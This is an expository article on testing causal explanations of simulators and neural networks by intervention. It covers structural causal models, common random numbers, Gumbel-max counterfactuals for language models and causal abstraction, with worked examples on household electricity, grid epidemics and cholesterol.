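# Testing causal explanations of simulators and neural networks by intervention

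## What is a causal explanation of a simulator or a neural network?

A causal explanation of a simulator or a neural network is an account of which parts of the system affect its behaviour and how. It is usually a much smaller model, with a handful of variables that a person can follow. Researchers test the small model by changing something in the large system, making the matching change in the small one and comparing the results. This idea of explanation comes from the philosophy of science, and the mathematics comes from the study of cause and effect in statistics and computer science.

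A hand-written simulator is a program whose rules people wrote one by one, such as rules for how particles repel each other, how agents trade or fall ill, or how the transistors in a circuit switch. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical example, an epidemic on a square grid. Each cell holds one person, who is susceptible, infected or recovered. At every time step, a susceptible person with $k$ infected neighbours catches the disease with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^k$, where $\alpha$ is the chance of catching it from a single infected neighbour. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and two infected neighbours, the probability is 0.19. Infected people recover at random, and recovered people lose their immunity at random. The rules fit in a few lines, but one has to run the program to find out how an outbreak on a large grid will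 go.

Running a simulator may take a lot of computation. *Simulation Intelligence* (Lavin, Krakauer and colleagues, 2021) counts this among the main limits on simulation, because it restricts both the detail of the model and the number of runs. Modellers therefore often build a surrogate model, a simpler model that they use in place of the original. They usually collect data from runs of the simulator and fit a faster model to them, as *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) describes. Brain modellers, for instance, use surrogates to search for parameter values whose outputs match EEG recordings. A surrogate can be a short set of handwritten equations or a trained neural network. A neural network surrogate is fast but no easier to understand than the simulator it replaces.

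A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which uses weights to turn one list of numbers (the activations) into another. Training sets the weights, so nobody writes the network's rules. After training, though, the forward pass (the calculation from input to output) is a program like any other. An engineer can stop it partway, read any activation, overwrite it and let the calculation continue.

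### Seeing, setting and "what would have happened"

Take a toy simulator of one household's electricity use on one day. It has three endogenous variables, meaning variables whose values the model's own equations determine: $A$ is 1 on a cold day and 0 on a warm one, $B$ is the number of electric heaters running, and $C$ is the electricity used. It also has three exogenous variables, which come from outside the model and which the model does not explain: $U_A$, $U_B$ and $U_C$, each an independent coin toss worth 0 or 1. The equations are

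$$A := U_A, \qquad B := A + U_B, \qquad C := 2A + B + U_C.$$

Cold weather switches on one heater, and the second coin may switch on another. A cold day also adds two units for hot water, each heater adds one unit, and the third coin may add one more for anything else. Together the equations and the coins make up a structural causal model, which consists of endogenous variables $V$, exogenous variables $U$, an equation for each endogenous variable, and a probability distribution over the exogenous ones. In *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) draw attention to the sign $:=$, which marks an assignment with a direction. The heaters depend on the weather, and we can't reverse the equation to make the weather depend on the heaters.

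Suppose someone averages the electricity use over the days in the household's logs when two heaters were running. Two heaters run only when the day is cold and the second coin comes up 1. So $A = 1$ on all of those days, $C$ is either 4 or 5, and the average is 4.5.

Suppose someone switches on two heaters regardless of the weather. This intervention is written $do(B = 2)$. It replaces the equation for $B$ with $B := 2$ and recomputes everything downstream. Heaters do not affect the weather, so $A$ is still a coin toss, and $C$ averages $1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5$. The figure from the logs was higher because two running heaters were a sign of a cold day, when hot water is used as well.

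A question about one particular day takes more work to answer. Suppose that last Tuesday was warm, one heater ran and the household used 2 units, and we want to know how much it would have used with two heaters. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give a three-step procedure. The first step is to infer the coins from the record, and here they must have been $U_A = 0$, $U_B = 1$ and $U_C = 1$. The second is to apply $do(B = 2)$. The third is to recompute the household's use with the same coins, which gives $C = 0 + 2 + 1 = 3$. The answer is a single number because the record of that Tuesday determines all three coins.

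So one model gives 4.5 to an observational question, 3.5 to an interventional one and 3 to a counterfactual one. In medicine the counterfactual answer can't be checked, because no doctor can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, and some critics regard such questions as unscientific for that reason. With a program we can easily check it by storing the random draws, changing one line and running the program again with the same draws.

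Real systems can be described in the same way, although deciding which of their variables are exogenous and which are endogenous takes some judgement. In the grid epidemic, Dyer and colleagues treat the random numbers that decide who falls ill as exogenous and each person's health at each step as endogenous. A crude lockdown is an intervention that sets $\alpha$ to zero for a period. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a small neural network's input as exogenous, its two hidden layers and output as endogenous, and the function that each layer computes as a structural equation. Setting a neuron to zero is an intervention, and so is replacing its value with the one it had in a run on another input. The network has no randomness of its own, so an intervention has exactly one result for a given input, and comparing that result with the unaltered run answers a counterfactual question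 about that input.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a study of how language models compensate for a disabled layer, treats a network's compute graph as its causal graph. The paper notes that this causal model describes the network's own calculation and doesn't imply anything about whether the network has learned what causes what in the outside world.

### Full access is not understanding

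By this standard, any neural network is already a complete causal model of itself. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) accept this in *Causal Abstraction*. The weights and activation functions account for everything the network does, and researchers can measure and alter them more precisely than anyone can measure and alter weather, brains or economies. But such an account gives a human reader no grasp of the principles at work. Progress beyond it has been patchy. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current methods typically explain only a narrow subset of a language model's capabilities, prompts or neurons.

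In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) showed how wide the gap can be. They applied the standard analyses of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, treating its transistors as neurons and the games it ran as behaviours. Another team had reconstructed the chip from microscope photographs, and the resulting simulation tracks all 3,510 transistors accurately enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Because engineers know exactly how the chip works, the results of the analyses could be checked against a known explanation.

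In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Of these lesions, 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games and 186 stopped exactly one. A transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong is still not specialised for that game. The transistors carry out small generic operations, such as parts of an addition, so knowing which ones a game needs to start is a poor guide to what they do in general.

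Recordings were misleading in other ways. A few transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of the five that the paper shows directly helps set that brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. Granger causality, which counts one signal as a cause of another if its past helps predict the other's future, correctly showed that the registers (small stores for numbers in use) influence the accumulator. For Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A technique that compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components correctly identified the clock and the read-write signal, but this does little to explain how the chip processes information.

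None of this produced the explanation that an undergraduate in electrical engineering learns, which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, combines the contents of some registers in its arithmetic unit, stores the result and starts again. That explanation hardly mentions transistors and instead describes modules, each built from many transistors.

The study does not seem to show that intervening on a system is useless. The lesions were interventions and their results were true, since Donkey Kong really does fail to start without certain transistors. But the results were about single transistors, and nobody had proposed a hypothesis about adders or registers for the experiment to test. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them, and they expect that a hypothesis about the right structure would be fairly easy to test.

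*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* takes up their challenge with the circuit that encodes a fruit fly's head direction. It works out the effective wiring, then searches for connection strengths that would make the circuit function as a ring attractor, a loop of neurons in which a patch of activity marks the current heading. This approach succeeded, but it involved fewer than a hundred neurons and started with a good idea of the circuit's purpose.

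### Why matching outputs is not enough

Checking whether a proposed explanation reproduces what the system does is an obvious test but a weak one, because an explanation with the wrong causes can pass it. In a rival model of the household simulator, the heaters come first. $B$ is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. $A$ is 0 if no heater is running, 1 if two are, and a coin toss if just one is. $C$ keeps its old equation. In this model heaters cause the weather, which is absurd, yet it produces every combination of $A$, $B$ and $C$ exactly as often as the original does. No log of untouched runs, however long, is enough to tell the two models apart, even though the log includes the inner variables as well as the final output. Switching on two heaters quickly distinguishes them. In the rival model, $do(B = 2)$ makes every day cold and the average use is 4.5, against 3.5 in the original.

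Different mechanisms can lead to the same observations, which is called equifinality. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a fundamental limitation of every criterion that relies on observation alone. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give an example from biology, in which the activity of two genes correlates equally strongly with a trait. Either gene can be used to predict the trait in organisms where neither has been altered. But knocking out the first gene reduces the trait because that gene causes it, while knocking out the second has no effect because it only shares a cause with the trait.

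*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that neural networks trained on simple arithmetic can learn different algorithms, depending on their random starting weights and training settings, and sometimes run several at once. A person who checks only the answers cannot tell which algorithm a given network uses. Observing the network's internal states without changing them is of limited help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of research into the workings of neural networks, notes that many different predictive models can fit the same data about those states equally well.

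### Explanations that answer "what if" questions

The rival household model fits the record but wrongly predicts what happens when someone adjusts a heater, which disqualifies it as a causal explanation on the interventionist view. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward each developed a well-known version of this view. On Woodward's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) presents it, $C$ causes $E$ if some possible intervention on $C$ would change $E$ or its probabilities. A causal explanation of $E$ must let people work out how $E$ would have differed had $C$ been different.

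This requirement also excludes irrelevant facts. Coulomb's law explains the electric field around a straight charged wire, and a physicist can also use it to calculate what the field would be if the wire formed a loop. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field. Such explanations hold over a limited range. Hooke's law, for example, correctly gives the pull of a spring for moderate stretches but fails once the spring breaks. Anyone who claims that a model explains a system should therefore state which interventions the claim covers.

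Philosophers have objected that theories defining causation in terms of interventions are circular, because an intervention is itself a causal notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses this dispute. The objection matters little in practice for programs, because the intervention is an edit to a line of code or a stored number, and anyone can inspect what it changed.

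Surrogate models, which engineers build mostly for speed, can also serve as explanations. Dyer and colleagues suggest treating a simple surrogate as an interpretable explanation of the simulator it approximates, but warn that a surrogate fitted only to runs without interventions may misjudge the effects of a policy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* generalises the idea, proposing that an explanation of a computational system is a simpler model for answering a chosen set of causal questions about that system. Anyone who offers such an explanation should state the questions, the kinds of model allowed and how errors are measured.

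Méloux and colleagues use the same conception. The detailed system is the low-level model, $L$, the proposed explanation is the high-level model, $H$, and both are structural causal models. In one of their examples, $L$ is a box of simulated gas particles and $H$ is a gas law. In another, $L$ is a population of individual predators and prey, and $H$ is a pair of equations for the sizes of the two populations. Their examples also include the 6502, where $L$ is the simulation of the transistors and $H$ describes the chip by its logic gates or by its instructions, the kind of account that the neuroscience methods never produced. We can answer every "what if" question with both models and compare the answers, provided someone has specified which states of $L$, and which changes to it, correspond to which in $H$.

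## Which variables should be exogenous and which endogenous?

Before comparing a simulator with a proposed explanation, the modeller has to write the simulator as a structural causal model, and the program's code doesn't determine how to do it. The choice matters because an intervention can override only endogenous variables. In the household simulator, if the modeller had made the number of heaters, $B$, exogenous, it would be set outside the model and tend to be higher on cold days. This version would still reproduce the household's logs perfectly. But it has no equation linking heaters to the weather, so $do(A = 1)$, which makes every day cold, doesn't change the number of heaters. Average electricity use then comes out at 3.5 instead of the correct 4. The modeller also couldn't use this version to work out what happens if the household switches on two heaters, because there is no equation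 for $B$ to replace.

### The epidemic simulator as a set of equations

Dyer, Bishop and colleagues sort the variables of the grid epidemic in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models* (2024), the conference version of their paper on surrogates. They make endogenous whatever a policymaker may want to set. That covers the share of people infected at the start, $I_0$, each person's health at each step, $x_{t,n}$, and the rates $\theta_t = (\alpha_t, \beta_t, \gamma_t)$ at which people catch the disease, recover and lose immunity. The exogenous variables are a starting share $a$, a set of rates $v$, and a random number $u_{t,n}$ between 0 and 1 for every person at every step. The first equations are

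$$I_0 := a, \qquad \theta_t := v, \qquad x_{0,n} := \mathbf{1}[u_{0,n} < I_0],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if not. Copying $v$ into a separate $\theta_t$ for every step may look pointless, since without interventions all the copies are equal. But it lets a policy change the rates in week three and leave the other weeks alone.

Health is 0 for susceptible, 1 for infected and 2 for recovered. Person $n$ then changes from one step to the next by the equation

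$$x_{t+1,n} := \begin{cases} \mathbf{1}[u_{t+1,n} < p_{t,n}] & \text{if } x_{t,n} = 0,\\ 1 + \mathbf{1}[u_{t+1,n} < \beta_{t+1}] & \text{if } x_{t,n} = 1,\\ 2\,(1 - \mathbf{1}[u_{t+1,n} < \gamma_{t+1}]) & \text{if } x_{t,n} = 2, \end{cases}$$

where $p_{t,n} = 1-(1-\alpha_{t+1})^k$ is the chance of infection with $k$ infected neighbours. All the randomness is in $u$, and once $u$ has a value the rest is arithmetic. Take the earlier case of a susceptible person with two infected neighbours, where $p = 0.19$. If the draw is 0.15, the person falls ill. The lockdown becomes $do(\theta_t = (0, \beta, \gamma))$ for each step it lasts. It makes $p$ zero, and with the same draw of 0.15 the person stays healthy.

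A modeller can also approximate a vaccine that wears off by setting $x_{0,n} = 2$ for chosen people, which makes them immune at the start. But a mask rule and a ban on gatherings both appear in this model as a lower $\alpha$, so they can't be distinguished. Testing an explanation of how masks work would require splitting $\alpha$ into two endogenous variables, the number of contacts and the risk per contact.

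### A neural network and its inputs

For a small feedforward network with input $X$, two hidden layers and an output, the equations might be

$$h_1 := \sigma(W_1 X), \qquad h_2 := \sigma(W_2 h_1), \qquad Y := W_3 h_2,$$

where $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ hold the weights and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The input is the only exogenous variable, so all the variation between unaltered runs comes from it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* therefore requires a tester to state the distribution from which the inputs come, along with the distribution of interventions. A score for an explanation is an average over both, and if either changes, so does the claim.

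Whether an explanation passes a test can depend on which inputs the tester uses. Suppose a network has two hidden units. The first computes $\max(0, X)$, the second computes $\max(0, -X)$, and the output is their sum, which is the absolute value of $X$. Someone explains the network by saying that it copies its input through the first unit and that the second unit does nothing. This is right on positive inputs, because the second unit is always zero and swapping its value between runs changes nothing. The explanation fails once the tester includes negative inputs. The network is the same in both cases, but the explanation has to account for different behaviour under each input distribution.

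The equations above treat the weights as constants, so no intervention can change them individually. Three studies of language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, divide exogenous from endogenous variables differently. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) treat the prompt as exogenous and the text so far as endogenous, so that they can change a word partway through and see how the rest would have gone. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) study edits to the model, so they make the weights endogenous too. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) compare whole models and add a variable for which model is running. They list that variable as exogenous but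 set it with $do$, which strictly requires an endogenous copy, like $I_0$ in the epidemic.

### The same draws, before and after

If we hold the exogenous values fixed, we can compare two versions of a single run instead of only two collections of runs. For example, suppose a grid contains only two people, Ann and Ben, who are neighbours. Ann starts infected and Ben starts susceptible, with $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The lockdown lasts for the first step only.

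| Step | Ann's draw | Ben's draw | Without lockdown | With lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | Ann infected, Ben susceptible | Ann infected, Ben susceptible |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Ann infected, Ben infected | Ann infected, Ben susceptible |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Ann recovered, Ben infected | Ann recovered, Ben susceptible |

In this run the lockdown kept Ben from catching the disease, because Ann recovered before she could infect him. If his second draw had been 0.35, he would have caught it one step later.

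Over many runs, Ben falls ill within the two steps 52% of the time without the lockdown and 20% of the time with it. Comparing distributions gives only these two rates. Matching the draws also shows how the lockdown changes each run. It prevents Ben's infection in 32% of all runs and delays it by a step in 8%, while in 12% he falls ill at the same step either way, and there are no runs in which the lockdown makes him ill. If someone instead pairs each run with a lockdown run that has unrelated draws, Ben will fall ill only under the lockdown in about 10% of the pairs, which would wrongly suggest that the lockdown had infected him.

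*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) similarly sorts the possible draws for one exposure. If a vaccine lowers the risk of infection from 0.4 to 0.1, a person whose draw is below 0.1 is infected with or without the vaccine, a person whose draw is between 0.1 and 0.4 is infected only without it, and a person whose draw is above 0.4 is not infected in either case. The draw therefore shows whether the vaccine could have prevented a particular infection.

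In practice the draws come from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence. The seed stands for all the random draws, so one way to try to hold them fixed is to run the program twice with the same seed. This works for the epidemic equations, where everyone uses exactly one draw per step whatever happens, but it fails in programs that draw numbers only as they need them.

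Buffalo and colleagues give an example of a program that simulates two people who cannot infect each other. The program draws a random number for the first person, who falls ill if it is below their risk of illness. If they fall ill, the program draws another number to set the length of the incubation period. It then repeats the process for the second person. Suppose each person has a risk of 0.5, a vaccine cuts the first person's risk to 0.1, and the sequence of draws is 0.3, 0.7, 0.4. Without the vaccine, the first person falls ill, 0.7 sets their incubation period, and the second person gets 0.4 and also falls ill. With the vaccine, the first person stays healthy, so the second person gets 0.7 and stays healthy too, and the vaccine seems to have protected them both. An accurate causal model of this program needs an extra endogenous variable for the position of the second person's draw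 in the sequence, because that position depends on the first person's health.

Misaligned draws don't bias the distribution of results within either scenario, so averages over many runs are still right, but runs that share a seed are no longer properly paired across scenarios. Buffalo and colleagues propose computing each draw from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, person 2", so that other events can't shift it. A modeller can check for misalignment by adding a placebo vaccine that uses up draws but has no effect. Any change in the results shows that draws are misaligned, although unchanged results don't prove that they are aligned.

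The modeller still has to decide which events count as the same in both scenarios. Suppose a patient has an appointment with one nurse in the first scenario but sees another in the second because that nurse is off sick. The modeller could assign the random draw for infection to the appointment, so that both scenarios share it, or to the pair of people, so that they don't. Buffalo and colleagues regard this choice as a modelling assumption that software can't make for the modeller.

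Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, compared matched draws with the usual practice of reusing the seed for a single sequence. In one simulation, a programme against severe bleeding after childbirth reached 10% of mothers. Matched draws gave the same precision on maternal deaths with 38 times fewer runs. In another, a male circumcision programme appeared to increase HIV infections in many of the unmatched pairs. Very few matched pairs showed an increase, and those increases could be genuine, since changing who infects whom may occasionally do harm. Matching saved the most runs for small effects over short periods. For infections averted, the saving shrank from 24 times fewer runs over five years to 1.4 times fewer over fifty, as the programme came to affect almost everybody.

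### Matching draws between two models

Comparing a low-level model $L$ with a high-level model $H$ run by run is harder, because the two usually have different random draws. This is a minor problem for a deterministic neural network, because testers can give both models the same input or, if $H$ takes digits and the network takes images, state which digit each image shows. It can be serious for a simulator such as the grid epidemic, which uses a draw for every person at every step, while a model of the total number infected may use only one per step.

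A small example shows what can go wrong. In $L$, two people each fall ill with probability $r$, depending on their own random draws. $H$ tracks only the number of people ill and uses a single draw $w$. The number is 0 if $w < (1-r)^2$, 2 if $w \geq 1 - r^2$, and 1 otherwise. Each number has the same probability in $H$ as in $L$ for every $r$, so comparing distributions will never reveal a difference under interventions on $r$.

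Suppose the draws in one run of $L$ are 0.3 and 0.8. As $r$ rises from 0 to 1, the first person falls ill when $r$ passes 0.3 and the second when $r$ passes 0.8. For the number ill in $H$ to go from 0 to 1 at $r = 0.3$, $w$ must be 0.49, but for it to go from 1 to 2 at $r = 0.8$, $w$ must be 0.36, so no single value of $w$ matches both changes. With $w = 0.49$, the models agree at $r = 0.25$ and $r = 0.5$, but at $r = 0.75$ one person is ill in $L$ and two are ill in $H$.

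A run-by-run comparison needs a map that turns the draws of $L$ into draws of $H$, and that map is part of the explanation under test. A poor map can make a good explanation look bad, and sometimes no perfect map exists. Without one, a tester can still compare distributions. The tester runs $L$ many times under an intervention, translates each result into the terms of $H$, and checks whether the translated results have the same distribution as those of $H$ under the matching intervention. Dyer and colleagues define a perfect match between a simulator and its surrogate this way, so they need no map between draws. This test can check averages, variances and the risk of a rare disaster. It can't show whether $H$ gives the right answer about a particular run, or which infections a lockdown prevented.

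### When a language model picks its words at random

In most language models, the network gives every token a probability at each position, and a sampler randomly draws one. A structural causal model of this step needs an equation that takes the probabilities and an explicit random draw and returns a token. Many different equations produce tokens with the right probabilities but imply different counterfactuals.

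Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, illustrate this with four possible outcomes. An intervention changes their probabilities from 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The result without the intervention was outcome 2, and the question is what it would have been with the intervention. One way to sample is to divide a line from 0 to 1 into one segment per outcome, each as long as its probability, and choose the outcome whose segment contains a uniform random draw. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the draw must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, which is outcome 3's segment after the intervention. In the order 1, 2, 4, 3, that range is part of outcome 4's segment. If outcome 2 comes first, its segment doesn't move, so the result stays the same. All three orders give the same outcome probabilities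 as each other, both with and without the intervention, so no amount of experimental data can distinguish between them.

The first answer is odd, because the intervention made outcome 3 less likely and left the probability of outcome 2 as it was. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition, counterfactual stability, that forbids such switches. The result may change from $i$ to $j$ only if the intervention multiplies the probability of $j$ by more than it multiplies that of $i$. They then show that a known sampling method, the Gumbel-max trick, meets the condition. Each outcome $i$ gets its own random number $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, with $u_i$ uniform between 0 and 1, and the result is

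$$\arg\max_i\,(\log p_i + g_i),$$

the outcome with the highest total. To answer a counterfactual question, one keeps the numbers $g_i$ and changes the probabilities. In the example, the result stays at outcome 2 with probability 10/13, or about 77%, and otherwise becomes outcome 4.

Chatzi and colleagues built this into two language models. They save the state of the random number generator at each token, so they can change a word and reuse the original noise at every later position. Restarting from the original seed would not work, because the rerun begins partway through the text and would assign the first draws to the wrong tokens. In one story, they changed the heroine's name from Captain Lyra to Captain Maeve. With fresh noise, the plot departed from the original after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence was identical, but the story later diverged and ended happily.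 Since the noise was the same, the new ending must come from the name, or from other words that changed because of it. Across 4,000 such edits to answers, text regenerated with the original noise was closer to the original on average than text regenerated with fresh noise.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran different models on the same noise and needed up to 75% fewer samples than with separate noise to reach the same conclusions on standard benchmarks. Sharing the noise changes how the models' answers are paired but leaves each model's own distribution of answers the same. The method assumes that the models share a vocabulary, because each random number belongs to a token. Models with different vocabularies have no obvious map between their draws, as with the two epidemic models. When judges compare answers two at a time, sharing the noise can also change the ranking of three or more models,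 however many answers the judges see.

If nobody saved the noise, it has to be inferred from the text. Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) call this inference from endogenous to exogenous values "abduction" in *CauSim*, a method for generating causal models as runnable code. For each position, Ravfogel and colleagues draw a total for the token that appeared, then draw lower totals for all the others, and subtract the log probabilities to get the noise. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so the result is a range of possible counterfactuals. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a study of generated student writing, adjusts the recovered noise to control how closely new text resembles a reference.

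Ravfogel and colleagues used their method to look for side effects of editing a model. They edited GPT2-XL, an older language model, to place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. About 55% of the new versions mentioned Rome, and the rest still mentioned Paris. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope. The edit also changed sentences unrelated to the Louvre by about 10–15%, measured by edit distance, the share of the text one would have to change to turn one version into the other.

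These changes show that the edit altered the model's probabilities, since the same noise and probabilities would have produced identical text. How much of the text changes depends partly on the Gumbel-max construction. In the four-outcome example, it switched the result 23% of the time even though the probability of outcome 2 had not changed, while one of the orderings never switched it. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice with a theorem about samplers that add independent noise from a single distribution to each token's log probability and pick the token with the highest sum. With more than two tokens, only Gumbel noise gives such a sampler the right probabilities. But a sampler need not work by adding noise, and Ravfogel and colleagues accept that other constructions could also satisfy counterfactual stability.

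Oberst and Sontag studied the treatment of sepsis, where nobody could look up which equation governs a patient. A language model's sampler, however, is code that its operator can read. According to Corvelo Benz and colleagues, the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, implements Gumbel-max. If a model uses that sampler, the Gumbel-max counterfactual describes the program that actually ran; otherwise, it describes a different program with the same probabilities.

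## When is a simpler causal model a valid account of a complex system?

Doctors used to regard the total cholesterol in a patient's blood as an important influence on heart disease. But when researchers changed people's diets to raise or lower it, some trials found that a higher total increased the risk of heart disease and others found that it reduced the risk. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) attribute the conflicting results to adding together two kinds of cholesterol. LDL raises the risk and HDL lowers it, so the effect of a higher total depends on which kind the diet raises.

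Suppose a low-level model $L$ has three variables: the amount of LDL, $A$, the amount of HDL, $B$, and a risk score, $R := 2A - B$. The high-level model $H$ keeps $R$ but replaces $A$ and $B$ with their total, $T = A + B$. One diet sets $A = 150$ and $B = 50$, so $T = 200$ and $R = 250$. Another sets $A = 50$ and $B = 150$, so $T$ is again 200, but $R = -50$. In $H$ both diets are the same intervention, $do(T = 200)$, so any single value that $H$ gives for $R$ is wrong for at least one of them. Spirtes and Scheines, who used the cholesterol example earlier, call such interventions ambiguous. More data wouldn't help, because the problem is the choice of $T$ as a variable.

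### Two routes to the same result

Rubenstein and colleagues propose a condition for a valid $H$, which they call exact transformation. It uses two maps. The abstraction map $\tau$ translates each state of $L$ into a state of $H$, here by adding $A$ and $B$ and keeping $R$. The map $\omega$ translates each allowed intervention on $L$ into an intervention on $H$, so it turns $do(A = 150, B = 50)$ into $do(T = 200)$. There are then two ways to get from a low-level intervention $i$ to a result in the terms of $H$:

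$$\begin{array}{ccc} i & \xrightarrow{\;\;\omega\;\;} & \omega(i)\\[2pt] \big\downarrow & & \big\downarrow\\[2pt] P_L^{do(i)} & \xrightarrow{\;\;\tau\;\;} & P_H^{do(\omega(i))} \end{array}$$

Going down and then across, one runs $L$ under $i$ and translates the results. Going across and then down, one translates the intervention and runs $H$. $H$ is an exact transformation of $L$ if both routes lead to the same distribution for every allowed $i$:

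$$\tau\big(P_L^{do(i)}\big) = P_H^{do(\omega(i))}.$$

Mathematicians say such a diagram commutes, and the general name for the relation is causal abstraction. The cholesterol diagram doesn't commute because the two diets share the top-right corner but lead to different values of $R$ along the bottom.

The definition also restricts $\omega$. Every intervention on $H$ must have at least one counterpart in $L$, since otherwise nobody could carry it out. $\omega$ must also preserve order. If one low-level intervention consists of another plus some extra settings, the same must hold for their translations. Rubenstein and colleagues show why order matters with two quantities that always cancel without intervention, $X_1 = E$ and $X_2 = -E$, and an $H$ that tracks only their sum. Because the sum is then always zero, one could pair the untouched $L$ with $H$ under $do(\text{sum} = 0)$, and pair $L$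 under $do(X_2 = 0)$ with the untouched $H$. With suitable equations, all the distributions match. The order condition forbids this pairing, in which $H$ describes an untouched system as one that somebody has altered.

Adding variables together is sometimes legitimate. For linear models, Rubenstein and colleagues show that averages work if every cause has the same total effect. Suppose $Z_1 = 2W_1 + W_2$ and $Z_2 = W_1 + 2W_2$. Raising either $W$ by one unit raises the sum of the $Z$s by 3, so the average of the $Z$s is always three times the average of the $W$s. The cholesterol model doesn't meet this condition because its effects are $2$ and $-1$.

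In the same paper, Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a modeller can drop variables that affect nothing else, or that nobody intervenes on, and can replace some processes that unfold over time with a model of the equilibrium they settle into. Each result holds for a stated set of interventions. The averaging result, for instance, covers setting all the $W$s at once or all the $Z$s at once, but not setting one of them alone. They warn that allowing more interventions would make the simplifications inexact.

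### Repairing the cholesterol model

Because validity depends on which interventions are allowed, one possible repair is to narrow the claim. If every allowed diet leaves LDL and HDL in a ratio of three to one, the equation $R := 1.25\,T$ is correct for all of them, and $T$ is a good causal variable. But $H$ must also match people who are on no diet, so either their LDL and HDL must be in the same ratio or the claim must be limited to dieters.

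Another repair is to replace $T$ with $N = 2A - B$, since any diet that gives $N = 250$ also gives $R = 250$. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) states the general rule that several treatments can be merged into one only if each individual has the same outcome under all of them. Unlike $T$, $N$ merges only diets that satisfy this rule. In an example this small, though, $N$ does little more than restate $R$.

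A modeller can also keep $T$ and specify how a trial assigns the diets. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, require this for every high-level intervention, in the form of a probability distribution over the low-level ways of carrying it out. If the trial assigns the two diets by coin toss, $H$ can give $R$ as 250 or $-50$ with equal probability, which will match the trial's results. This version of $H$ won't help a patient who knows which diet they are on, and its probabilities will be wrong for a trial that assigns one diet more often than the other.

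### What exact transformation lets through

Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* that the definition accepts too much. They show that two models with nothing in common can each be an exact transformation of the other. For example, a weather program and a chess program might each run on one fixed input, with no interventions allowed. We can then map every state of the weather program to the chess program's final state, and every state of the chess program to the weather program's final state. Both diagrams commute because each contains only one case.

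Their remedy is to require a match for every probability distribution over the exogenous variables of $L$, not just one. For all the cases that matter here, this is the same as requiring a map $\tau_U$ from the draws of $L$ to the draws of $H$ such that

$$\tau\big(L(u, i)\big) = H\big(\tau_U(u),\, \omega(i)\big)$$

for every draw $u$ and allowed intervention $i$, where $L(u,i)$ is the state that $L$ reaches with those draws under that intervention. So the stricter notion compares the models run by run. The earlier model that counts how many of two people fall ill has the right distribution at every level of risk, which makes it an exact transformation, but it fails here because no map between the draws exists.

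A free choice of $\omega$ is also a problem because it can make models with different causal structures match. For example, two models might each describe a pair of lamps. In one, the first lamp controls the second, and a tester may set only the first. In the other, the lamps are independent, and a tester may only set both at once, to the same value. If $\omega$ pairs "switch on the first lamp" with "switch on both", the models match in both directions.

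Beckers and Halpern therefore derive $\omega$ from $\tau$. An intervention on $L$ leaves a set of states possible, which $\tau$ maps to a set of states of $H$. If some intervention on $H$ leaves exactly that set possible, the two interventions correspond. Otherwise, the low-level intervention has no counterpart. Setting $A = 150$ and $B = 50$ leaves only $T = 200$, so it corresponds to $do(T = 200)$. Setting $A = 150$ alone, when $B$ can range from 0 to 300, leaves $T$ anywhere from 150 to 450. No intervention on $T$ leaves exactly that range, so we cannot use $H$ to ask what happens when only LDL changes.

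They also require every state of $H$ to be the translation of some state of $L$. Without this rule, $H$ could include an extra switch that is on in every translated state, and the equations for what happens when it is off could be arbitrary because no test could check them.

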